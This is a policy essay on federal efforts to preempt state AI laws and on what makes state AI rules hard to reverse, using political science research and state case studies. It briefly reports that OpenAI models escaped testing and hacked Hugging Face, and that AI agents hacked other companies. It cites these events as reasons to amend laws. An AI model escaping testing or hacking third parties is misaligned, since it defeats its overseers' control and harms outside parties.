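Within five months, Republicans were again trying to preempt state enforcement of AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new preemption language. In a November 26 letter, the Office of Representative Matsui (2025) opposed adding a freeze to the annual defense bill and opposed related proposals. Congress left the freeze out of the defense bill, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

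The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also contained the threat to broadband money that helped stall Virginia's AI bills. The task force had won no ruling against a state AI law by the end of November 2026, so the order's main effect was probably on legislators.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that technology companies and investors praised the proposal, but that it put Washington in conflict with both Republican and Democratic states. The White House asked for only partial preemption. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it wanted states to keep enforcing general child-protection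 laws, including those on AI-generated sexual abuse material.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" if it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts sometimes find that federal law overrides a state law even without an explicit provision, for example when a company cannot obey both. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even if the commission adopts the statement, a court would have to accept its theory before any state law was overturned.

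### From a freeze to a floor

The most detailed proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

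The draft would have displaced existing state laws as well as future ones. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a clause that would have stopped states from keeping such laws in effect. Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as affected, along with part of California's watermark law and its rule that developers summarize their training data. It said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws, since developers would owe similar duties under federal law and state attorneys general could still enforce them.

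Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists those duties, which included incident reports, whistleblower protections and the use of independent verifiers. Critics thought the duties were too little to get in exchange for preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

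The draft also lacked firm political support. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that a House Democratic commission on AI declined to support it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill. The Office of Representative Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill grew out of the June draft. The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases, so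 Colorado's act on automated decisions would be largely unaffected.

Because of the word "new", a state could argue that the bill stops only future duties, not those in laws already in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If courts followed the summary, all three would lose their main duties on the same day. Unlike the June draft, the summary gives no end date for preemption.

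The bill would preempt some state rules, but it could still leave people better protected than before. Large developers would need a yearly audit, and the very largest would also have to keep an independent verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Developers would have to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt, which New York's final law usually does not require.

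They would also depend more on whoever was president. A Commerce Department official would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the verifiers, and could raise the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. A president who disliked the law could appoint someone to apply it narrowly, without asking Congress to repeal it.

| Date | Attempt | What it would do to state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
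|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Budget bill | Stop enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| November 2025 | Defense bill | Stop enforcement of AI laws | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge laws in court and withhold some broadband money | In force, but no court ruling against a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress for a light national standard | No statute |
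| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Preempt laws on model development for three years | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Argue that federal law already displaces some state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new state duties on developers in three areas | Not passed; Trahan wants to protect stronger state laws |

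### What the change of Congress means for preemption

The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the full chamber by mid-September. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

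*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers by then. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Only 16 months after the Senate voted to remove a ten-year freeze, a sponsor of the main House bill wanted federal law to set just a minimum.

A federal floor would be hard to apply. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours but counts few events as incidents. If federal law allowed a week but covered more events, either rule could be considered more protective. Congress would have to say whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, and whether a court or a federal agency would decide. An agency under a president hostile to state AI laws could use that power to strike down the rules the floor was meant to protect.

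Democrats want to pass some kind of AI rules quickly. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described a debate among Senate Democrats about how to set guardrails early in the new Congress. Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies. A letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) to the candidates for that post called for a "day-one plan" and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. It does not mention state laws.

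Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. That would be four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, if the Senate keeps the filibuster, and 11 short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. Any federal AI law will therefore need some Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

The election has made a standalone freeze on state AI laws very unlikely for the next two years. It may have made a compromise more likely, since Democrats want strict federal duties and the president wants one national rulebook. State laws on frontier AI would be most at risk in such a deal, because a federal law on the same subject would give Democrats a defensible reason to give them up.

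### What research on older policies predicts

Political scientists have studied the same question in other fields. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change a policy. He argued that policies become more stable as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as each group becomes more united.

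In an earlier test, published in 1999, Tsebelis counted important laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments made fewer of them when they included more parties with views further apart. They made more when they differed sharply from the previous government or lasted longer.

The federal government and most states formally have the same veto players: two legislative chambers and an executive. But the Senate's 60-vote rule makes federal laws harder to pass and to repeal, and one-party control makes the states' veto players less independent. Tsebelis noted that a veto player whose views lie between those of the others adds no further obstacle to changing policy. When Democrats hold both chambers and the governor's office, as they did throughout Colorado's two-year dispute, getting all three to agree may be little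 harder than getting the agreement of one.

State legislatures are also small. If every member votes, 33 representatives, 18 senators and the governor can repeal a law in Colorado. Repealing a federal law usually takes 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president. A company or advocacy group can reach 52 people much more easily than 279.

One-party control does make policy more stable. *After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) tracked every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003 to see which ones Congress later cut or ended. Programs were more likely to be ended when the party balance in Congress had shifted since their creation. Democrats have controlled California's government since 2011 and those of New York, Illinois and Colorado since 2019, so their AI laws have not faced that risk.

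These two findings are compatible. Tsebelis explains how easily a government can change a policy, while Berry, Burden and Howell help explain when it will want to. In a state with one dominant party, a change of mind among that party's leaders matters more than an election. Newsom, Hochul and Polis, all Democrats, blocked or cut back bills that Democratic legislatures had passed.

Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, tracked when Congress amended major federal laws. Congress was more likely to amend laws it had passed under divided government, with different parties in control of Congress and the White House. Colorado shows the limits of that measure, because one party controlled the state in 2024 but the governor was already asking for changes to its AI act when he signed it.

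Maltzman and Shipan also counted all amendments, whether they weakened a law or strengthened it. Much of the volatility in state AI policy likewise comes from both kinds of change. If California adds audits to SB 53 in 2027, the law will have changed within two years of taking effect, but people who thought it too weak would welcome the change.

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Sharece Thrower (2017) studied executive orders from 1937 to 2013. How long an order lasted depended both on how the president had issued it and on later politics, especially the ideological distance between that president and the one in office. Biden's AI order fits this pattern. His successor had campaigned against it and could revoke it without a vote in Congress.

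All of these studies except Tsebelis's are about federal policy, and none covers a technology that changes as fast as AI. They are more useful for identifying the obstacles to repeal than for predicting whether a particular AI law will last.

### Why the number of states matters

State AI policy is harder to undo than federal policy because it is spread across many governments. Trump could end Biden's order with one signature, but opponents who want states to repeal their own regulation of frontier models would have to win in California, New York and Illinois, each with its own governor, legislative calendar and lobbyists. Trump's December 2025 order had not stopped this kind of state lawmaking six months later, ABC News found.

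Each of those governments is still easier to sway than Congress. One governor can block or rewrite a bill that nearly every legislator supported, as Hochul did. States also have to worry much more than Congress does about employers leaving. Colorado's business groups warned of this throughout the dispute over the 2024 act.

Frontier AI developers' threats to leave a state are weaker than those of companies in other industries. A developer that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin will usually still have to obey California's law unless it stops serving Californians, which would mean giving up one of the world's largest markets. Small states have less protection, since a company loses little money by withdrawing a product from a state with 1 percent of the country's population.

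### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how much the number of states could help. The figures are illustrative and not forecasts. Suppose that five states have the same rule and each has a 50 percent chance of keeping it for some period. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five drop it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The chance that at least one keeps it is therefore:

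1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 percent

Now add a 30 percent chance that Congress preempts all five rules. At least one rule survives only if Congress does not act, so the chance falls to:

0.7 × 97 percent ≈ 68 percent

Real states do not decide independently. Hochul started from California's text, Connecticut's governor did not want his state to act first, and the White House put pressure on several Republican states in the same few months. To include this, suppose that the five states sometimes make one shared decision, with a 50 percent chance that all keep the rule and a 50 percent chance that all drop it. The rest of the time they decide independently. If *c* is the chance of a shared decision, the chance that at least one state keeps the rule, before any preemption, is:

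0.5*c* + 0.97(1 − *c*)

| Chance of a shared decision | At least one state keeps the rule | With a 30 percent risk of preemption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 97 percent | 68 percent |
| 25 percent | 85 percent | 60 percent |
| 50 percent | 73 percent | 51 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 percent | 35 percent |

If the states share a decision half the time, five state rules are barely safer than one federal rule with a 50 percent chance of surviving. Shared decisions and federal preemption together remove nearly all the benefit of having five governments.

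One surviving state rule is enough for some subjects but not others. A safety framework published to comply with California law can be read anywhere, so a single large state can preserve much of the benefit. But a tenant in Denver gains nothing from an Illinois rule on automated decisions if Colorado drops its own. The chance that this tenant remains covered is 50 percent without preemption and 35 percent with it, however many other states have similar laws.

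The example also shows why companies and safety advocates can disagree about how stable policy is in the same states. If the states decide independently, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one keeps the rule and a 97 percent chance that at least one drops it. Advocates can therefore be almost certain that the protection will survive somewhere, while a company that operates in all five states can be almost certain that the rules it faces will change.

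States may also affect the risk of preemption, because companies will lobby harder for a federal override if state rules conflict. New York and Illinois reduced that pressure by copying California's definitions, but the shared wording made the three laws easier for Congress to replace with a single clause.

Preemption is easier to reverse than repeal. A preempted law usually stays in the state's code, and the state can enforce it again if Congress lifts the ban or lets it expire. Under the June draft, California could have enforced SB 53 again after three years, with no new vote in the legislature. To restore its repealed 2024 act, Colorado would have to pass it again.

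### Comparing statutes with statutes and orders with orders

Most claims that state AI policy is steadier than federal policy are based on comparing a state law, such as SB 53, with Biden's executive order. The comparison is useful to a company that has to follow both, but it provides little evidence of whether states keep their promises better than the federal government does.

| Type of policy | Federal record | State record |
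|---|---|---|
| Statutes | No general law on frontier models; narrower AI laws have lasted | Of at least eleven prominent AI laws signed since 2024, states cut back or repealed three |
| Executive orders | Biden's lasted less than 15 months; Trump's December 2025 order has lasted a year | Newsom's 2026 orders remain, but no new governor has yet taken over |
| Agency rules | Reporting rule never finished; chip export rule withdrawn before most companies had to comply | Colorado was still writing its rules in the autumn of 2026 |

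Congress has passed a few narrower AI statutes. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, became law in January 2021 as part of a defense bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto. It has remained in force through two changes of president. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither law places heavy duties on AI developers, and few people had a strong reason to oppose either one.

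Short, specific state laws have also lasted. Congress has never passed an AI law as broad as Colorado's 2024 act, so nobody knows whether it would have kept one. A law's breadth and the strength of its opponents seem to affect its survival more than the level of government that passed it.

The difference between state and federal executive orders may also be smaller than it looks, because no unfriendly successor has yet been in a position to revoke Newsom's. Governor-elect Becerra will be able to revoke them in January 2027 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. He will probably keep them, but only because he agrees with Newsom. He has praised the report that one of the orders produced.

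If Congress passed a frontier AI law, it would probably be harder to repeal than any of the state laws, because repeal would take more votes in a more divided legislature. But it would also leave the country with one rule instead of several, and a hostile president could enforce that rule weakly for four years, whereas no single governor can weaken all of the state laws.

On the evidence so far, the states as a group have been a steadier source of frontier AI rules than presidential orders and voluntary accords, which are nearly all the federal government has produced for frontier developers. But a resident or company that depends on one state's law has little reason to think it more durable than an act of Congress would be. The states' collective advantage could also disappear in 2027 if Democrats accept preemption in exchange for a federal safety law.

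## What makes a state AI rule harder to reverse, and should it be?

A state AI rule is hardest to reverse when its duties begin before the legislature meets again and some of the companies it covers would rather keep it. SB 53 met the first condition from the start and the second within a year, while Colorado's 2024 act met neither. In California, a rule is also harder to reverse if voters pass it, because the legislature usually cannot change a law that voters passed. This would protect weak AI rules as much as strong ones. Duties to disclose and report most deserve protection, because they provide the evidence needed to correct the other rules.

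### Why reforms erode after they pass

The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), followed major federal reforms, such as airline deregulation and emissions trading, to see which ones lasted. He found that the fight over a law continues after it passes, because its opponents can regroup and its supporters eventually lose power. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he said durable laws build groups of supporters, divide opponents and lead companies to make investments that are hard to undo. After deregulation, for example, airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, so returning to government-assigned routes would have been expensive for them.

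New laws have had little time to do any of this. Patashnik cited the study by Berry, Burden and Howell, which found that a federal program had a 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or ended in each year of its first decade. At that rate, between a third and two fifths of programs would change or end within ten years.

Leah Stokes's *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020) is closer to the AI cases because it is about state laws, specifically clean-energy rules in Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Stokes argues that legislators and companies often cannot predict what a new, technical law will do, which she calls the "fog of enactment". As the law takes effect, the companies it covers learn what it costs them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"* describes how utilities and conservative groups then organized across state lines, using what they learned from the states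 that acted first.

In 2008 Ohio required utilities to get a growing share of their power from renewable sources. In 2014 legislators froze the requirement for two years. In 2019 they cut it, ended the state's energy-efficiency targets and made customers subsidize nuclear and coal plants. Utilities helped drive the rollback, according to a Columbia University review of Stokes's book (2020). Federal prosecutors charged the Speaker of the Ohio House with taking bribes to pass the 2019 law, and a jury convicted him in 2023. Colorado legislators also postponed their AI law before they cut it, though nobody has alleged anything similar to the bribery in Ohio.

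Patashnik's warning signs do not fit the AI laws perfectly. He expects trouble for laws that impose large costs on a few groups and spread their benefits thinly. Frontier laws look like an extreme case because they burden a handful of companies to prevent disasters the public will never see. Yet Colorado's act, which covered thousands of businesses, fared much worse, probably because its costs were larger relative to the size of each company. A safety framework is a minor expense for a developer with $500 million in revenue, while an impact assessment could be a serious expense for a small firm.

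The law review article *Will Tax Reform Be Stable?* suggests judging a reform piece by piece, because politically extreme provisions are more likely to be reversed than moderate ones. State AI laws have followed this pattern. California and New York both dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models but kept the requirement to publish a safety plan.

### The wait before duties begin

Patashnik's work supports the idea that a long wait endangers a law. He writes that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health insurance law, struggled at first partly because some of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive.

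| Law | Signed | Duties due to begin | Wait | Full regular sessions in between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | None | Began on time |
| Texas HB 149 | June 2025 | January 2026 | 6 months | None | Began on time |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027, as amended | 12 months | One | Pending; legislature replaced the text as agreed |
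| Illinois HB 3773 | August 2024 | January 2026 | Nearly 17 months | One | Began on time |
| Illinois SB 315, audits only | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months | One | Pending |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | February 2026 | Over 20 months | One, plus a special session | Postponed, then repealed |

The number of legislative sessions between a law's signing and its effective date probably matters more than the number of months. California's legislators had gone home when Newsom signed SB 53, and they did not return until it was in force. The legislative calendar explains this timing more than strategy does. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a California law generally needs a two-thirds vote to take effect before the following January.

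A law can survive a long wait before it takes effect. Illinois legislators had a full session to weaken HB 3773, their law on AI in employment, but did not. The law required employers to do little more than give notice and comply with a ban on discrimination. A wait gives opponents time to weaken a law, but they also need a strong reason to try. Legislators also tend to allow more time before demanding laws take effect, and those laws would attract more opposition anyway, so the table cannot show how much the wait itself contributed.

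Shortening every delay before a rule takes effect would cause other problems. A small landlord cannot assess a screening tool in three months if the state has not yet explained what an assessment must contain. Illinois's later start date for audits is reasonable for companies, but it leaves the hardest requirement open to reversal for the longest time.

Opponents can also lengthen the wait by suing. In UC Santa Barbara's *Power Plays*, Stokes describes how limits on mercury pollution followed from a 1990 federal law, but utilities used lawsuits to delay them until 2011.

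### Companies with a reason to keep a law

A company that has already paid to comply with a law gains less from repeal, and it may not want competitors to avoid the same expense. There is little evidence of this in AI so far. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to toughen it in August 2026. OpenAI had been subject to SB 53 for almost eight months by then, but the more likely reason for its request is that its own models had just escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face.

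A safety framework is also a weak kind of investment, because a developer could stop updating it at any time and save money, whereas an airline cannot easily abandon a hub. Audits may create stronger support for a rule. Moses notes that under California's SB 813, a voluntary audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone later sues it over harm from its AI. A company that had paid for a favorable audit would want to keep that rule, and so would the auditors whose business depended on it.

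Support from a few large companies can matter even if the rest of the industry objects. Because OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's audit bill, the trade group TechNet could not claim to speak for every major developer when it objected. Similarly, the Breakthrough Institute notes that some utilities backed state clean energy standards because the standards helped keep troubled nuclear plants in business. Such support lasts only while it serves the company's interests, so a developer that mainly wants uniform rules might give up a state law in return for a federal one.

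Votes from both parties may also make a law harder to reverse. Patashnik cites research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that one party passed alone. By that measure, Illinois's SB 315, which no House member opposed, should be harder to repeal. But a party can also turn against its own law, as Democrats did when they led the retreat from Colorado's act.

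### Shared text, agency discretion and reviews

The Governor of California (2026) noted in May that other states had "replicated and modeled" SB 53. When state laws match, developers gain less from lobbying any one state. If New York stopped requiring safety frameworks, a developer would still have to publish one for California. This protection covers only the shared duties. If Illinois dropped its audit requirement, developers would no longer have to undergo audits, because no other state requires them.

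Leaving details to an agency makes a law easier to change in both directions. According to a July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking. The final law only tells the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. Officials who oppose the law therefore cannot quietly shrink the list of companies covered, but supportive officials also cannot expand it after a small company builds a dangerous model.

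*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes California's SB 53 because it "lacks updateability". ARI sees this as a bigger problem for a federal law because California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can revise its statutes much more often than Congress does.

A scheduled review puts a rule at less risk than an expiration date does. SB 53 stays as it is if legislators ignore the department's first recommendations, which are due by January 1, 2027. Utah legislators renewed their state's disclosure law when it was about to expire, but they also narrowed it. Patashnik recommends early expiration dates only for programs whose beneficiaries will organize to renew them. Few people would lobby to keep summaries of catastrophic risk the way retirees would fight for dental coverage.

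### Laws that only voters can change

A legislature can normally amend or repeal any law an earlier one passed. California limits this power for initiative statutes, which citizens propose by petition and voters approve. Under the state constitution, as reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, the legislature's changes to such a law take effect "only when approved by the electors", unless the initiative allows otherwise. Gigafact reports that only one other state has a similar rule. The rule is meant to stop legislators from "undoing what the people have done", according to a California Supreme Court decision quoted by the California Globe.

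The people who draft an initiative can choose how hard it will be for the legislature to amend. Proposition 22, which let app companies treat their drivers as contractors, requires a seven-eighths vote in each house, or 35 of 40 senators and 70 of 80 Assembly members. Six senators can therefore block any amendment.

By contrast, the legislature can amend Proposition 24, the privacy initiative that voters approved the same year, by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. Its main backer, the real estate developer Alastair Mactaggart, had withdrawn an earlier initiative in 2018 in exchange for a privacy law from the legislature. Business groups then lobbied to narrow that law, and Mactaggart returned to the ballot in 2020 with a measure that legislators could not weaken.

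Even this protection has a gap. Proposition 24 left rules on automated decisions to a new privacy agency, which could narrow them without the legislature amending anything. In 2025, after objections from businesses and Newsom, the agency narrowed its draft to cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions.

Californians filed five AI initiatives for the November 2026 ballot, and none became law. Most initiatives in the state fail. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*, count 2,152 initiatives since 1911, of which 19 percent qualified for the ballot. Voters passed 35 percent of those, or about one in fifteen of all initiatives filed.

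Alexander Oldham proposed two of the five, which would have created state commissions to license AI companies and make them serve the public interest. SFist (2026) reported that Oldham withdrew both in late February, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". A measure from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity would have let a state board reverse the conversion of research charities into for-profit companies. Its campaign was still appealing to billionaires for money in December 2025.

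The other two concerned children and chatbots. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) compares their amendment clauses. The version from Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, let a simple majority of legislators amend it. OpenAI's competing version proposed weaker rules, which CalMatters (2026) described as largely reflecting existing law, and required a two-thirds majority to amend them.

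In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense merged their proposals into a constitutional amendment. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the merged version dropped the right for families to sue that was in Common Sense's proposal and relied on the attorney general for enforcement instead. In March a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged OpenAI to withdraw the amendment, arguing that it "cements child-safety protections that are too narrow".

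The subject returned to the legislature, which passed SB 1119. The bill sets time limits for minors and creates a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill even though it lets children who suffer actual harm sue, a right the ballot measure would have denied families. The prospect of a ballot fight may have helped the bill pass.

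### The case for keeping AI rules easy to amend

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised a solution "adaptable to this fast-moving technology" (Governor of California, 2024). Later events have supported him on this point. DeepSeek's cheap model exposed a gap in SB 1047's cost threshold, and the agents that hacked other companies exposed one in SB 53's definition of an incident. If SB 53 had Proposition 22's amendment clause, six senators could now stop the state from fixing that definition.

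Legislators knew they might be wrong about SB 53. Its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". Stokes's fog of enactment supports the same conclusion. If nobody can predict what a technical law will do, locking it in also locks in its mistakes, and other people have to live with them. The Breakthrough Institute notes that some state policies on rooftop solar shifted costs from rich households to poorer ones. Repealing such a policy could be an improvement.

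Rules that are easy to amend are also easier to pass. A governor who doubts a bill may sign it if the state can revise it later, and a legislator may accept a modest law as a first step. California's chatbot rules grew this way, with SB 1119 building on existing law. The November proposals from California's governor would build on SB 53 in the same way. An initiative that made the 2025 compromise hard to change would have suited companies that wanted nothing stricter.

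This is a convincing case against locking in thresholds, definitions and deadlines. It is less convincing as a defense of leaving everything open to change, because companies can send lobbyists to every session, while a job applicant rejected by software may not know that a law has changed. New York, Colorado and Utah each reopened an AI law after signing it and removed or narrowed its duties.

A clause like Proposition 24's, which permits changes only in one direction, could lead to years of litigation if applied to AI. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's test of training costs and added a test of company revenue, which covers some developers that the old test missed and exempts others that it covered. A judge would struggle to decide whether such a change furthered the law's purpose. The clause would work better for a simple duty, such as reporting serious incidents to the state, because anyone can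 see whether an amendment means fewer reports.

### Telling correction from retreat

Three questions help to judge a proposed change. Does it keep the rule's purpose? Does it respond to evidence? Who asked for it?

The purpose has to be specific, because almost any cut is compatible with "balancing safety and innovation". It is better to ask what the provision would have required a company to do or find out. Evidence can include experience with the law, new incidents, or a clear demonstration that some companies cannot comply.

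Knowing who asked for a change helps in judging it but doesn't settle whether it was justified. Companies often know best where a rule fails, and a request that goes against a company's own interest, like OpenAI's on SB 53, deserves extra weight. The public record sometimes helps identify who asked. A September 2025 analysis from the California Assembly states that legislators had amended SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

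Colorado's impact assessments are a useful test because the answers are mixed. They were meant to find discrimination before anyone complained, and nothing in the 2026 act requires companies to do that.

The evidence supported a smaller change. Because the 2024 act never took effect, nobody had measured what the assessments cost or what they uncovered. The burden on small firms was a reason to exempt them or shift the work to developers, but it didn't justify excusing a national employer with its own data scientists.

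The pressure for a lighter law came mainly from businesses and Governor Polis. Consumer advocates accepted the loss of the assessments, which is some evidence in favor of the change, but they did so only as part of a trade. On balance, removing the assessments was a retreat. Requiring developers to assess each product once and share the results with their customers would have been a correction, even if every business in the state had asked for it.
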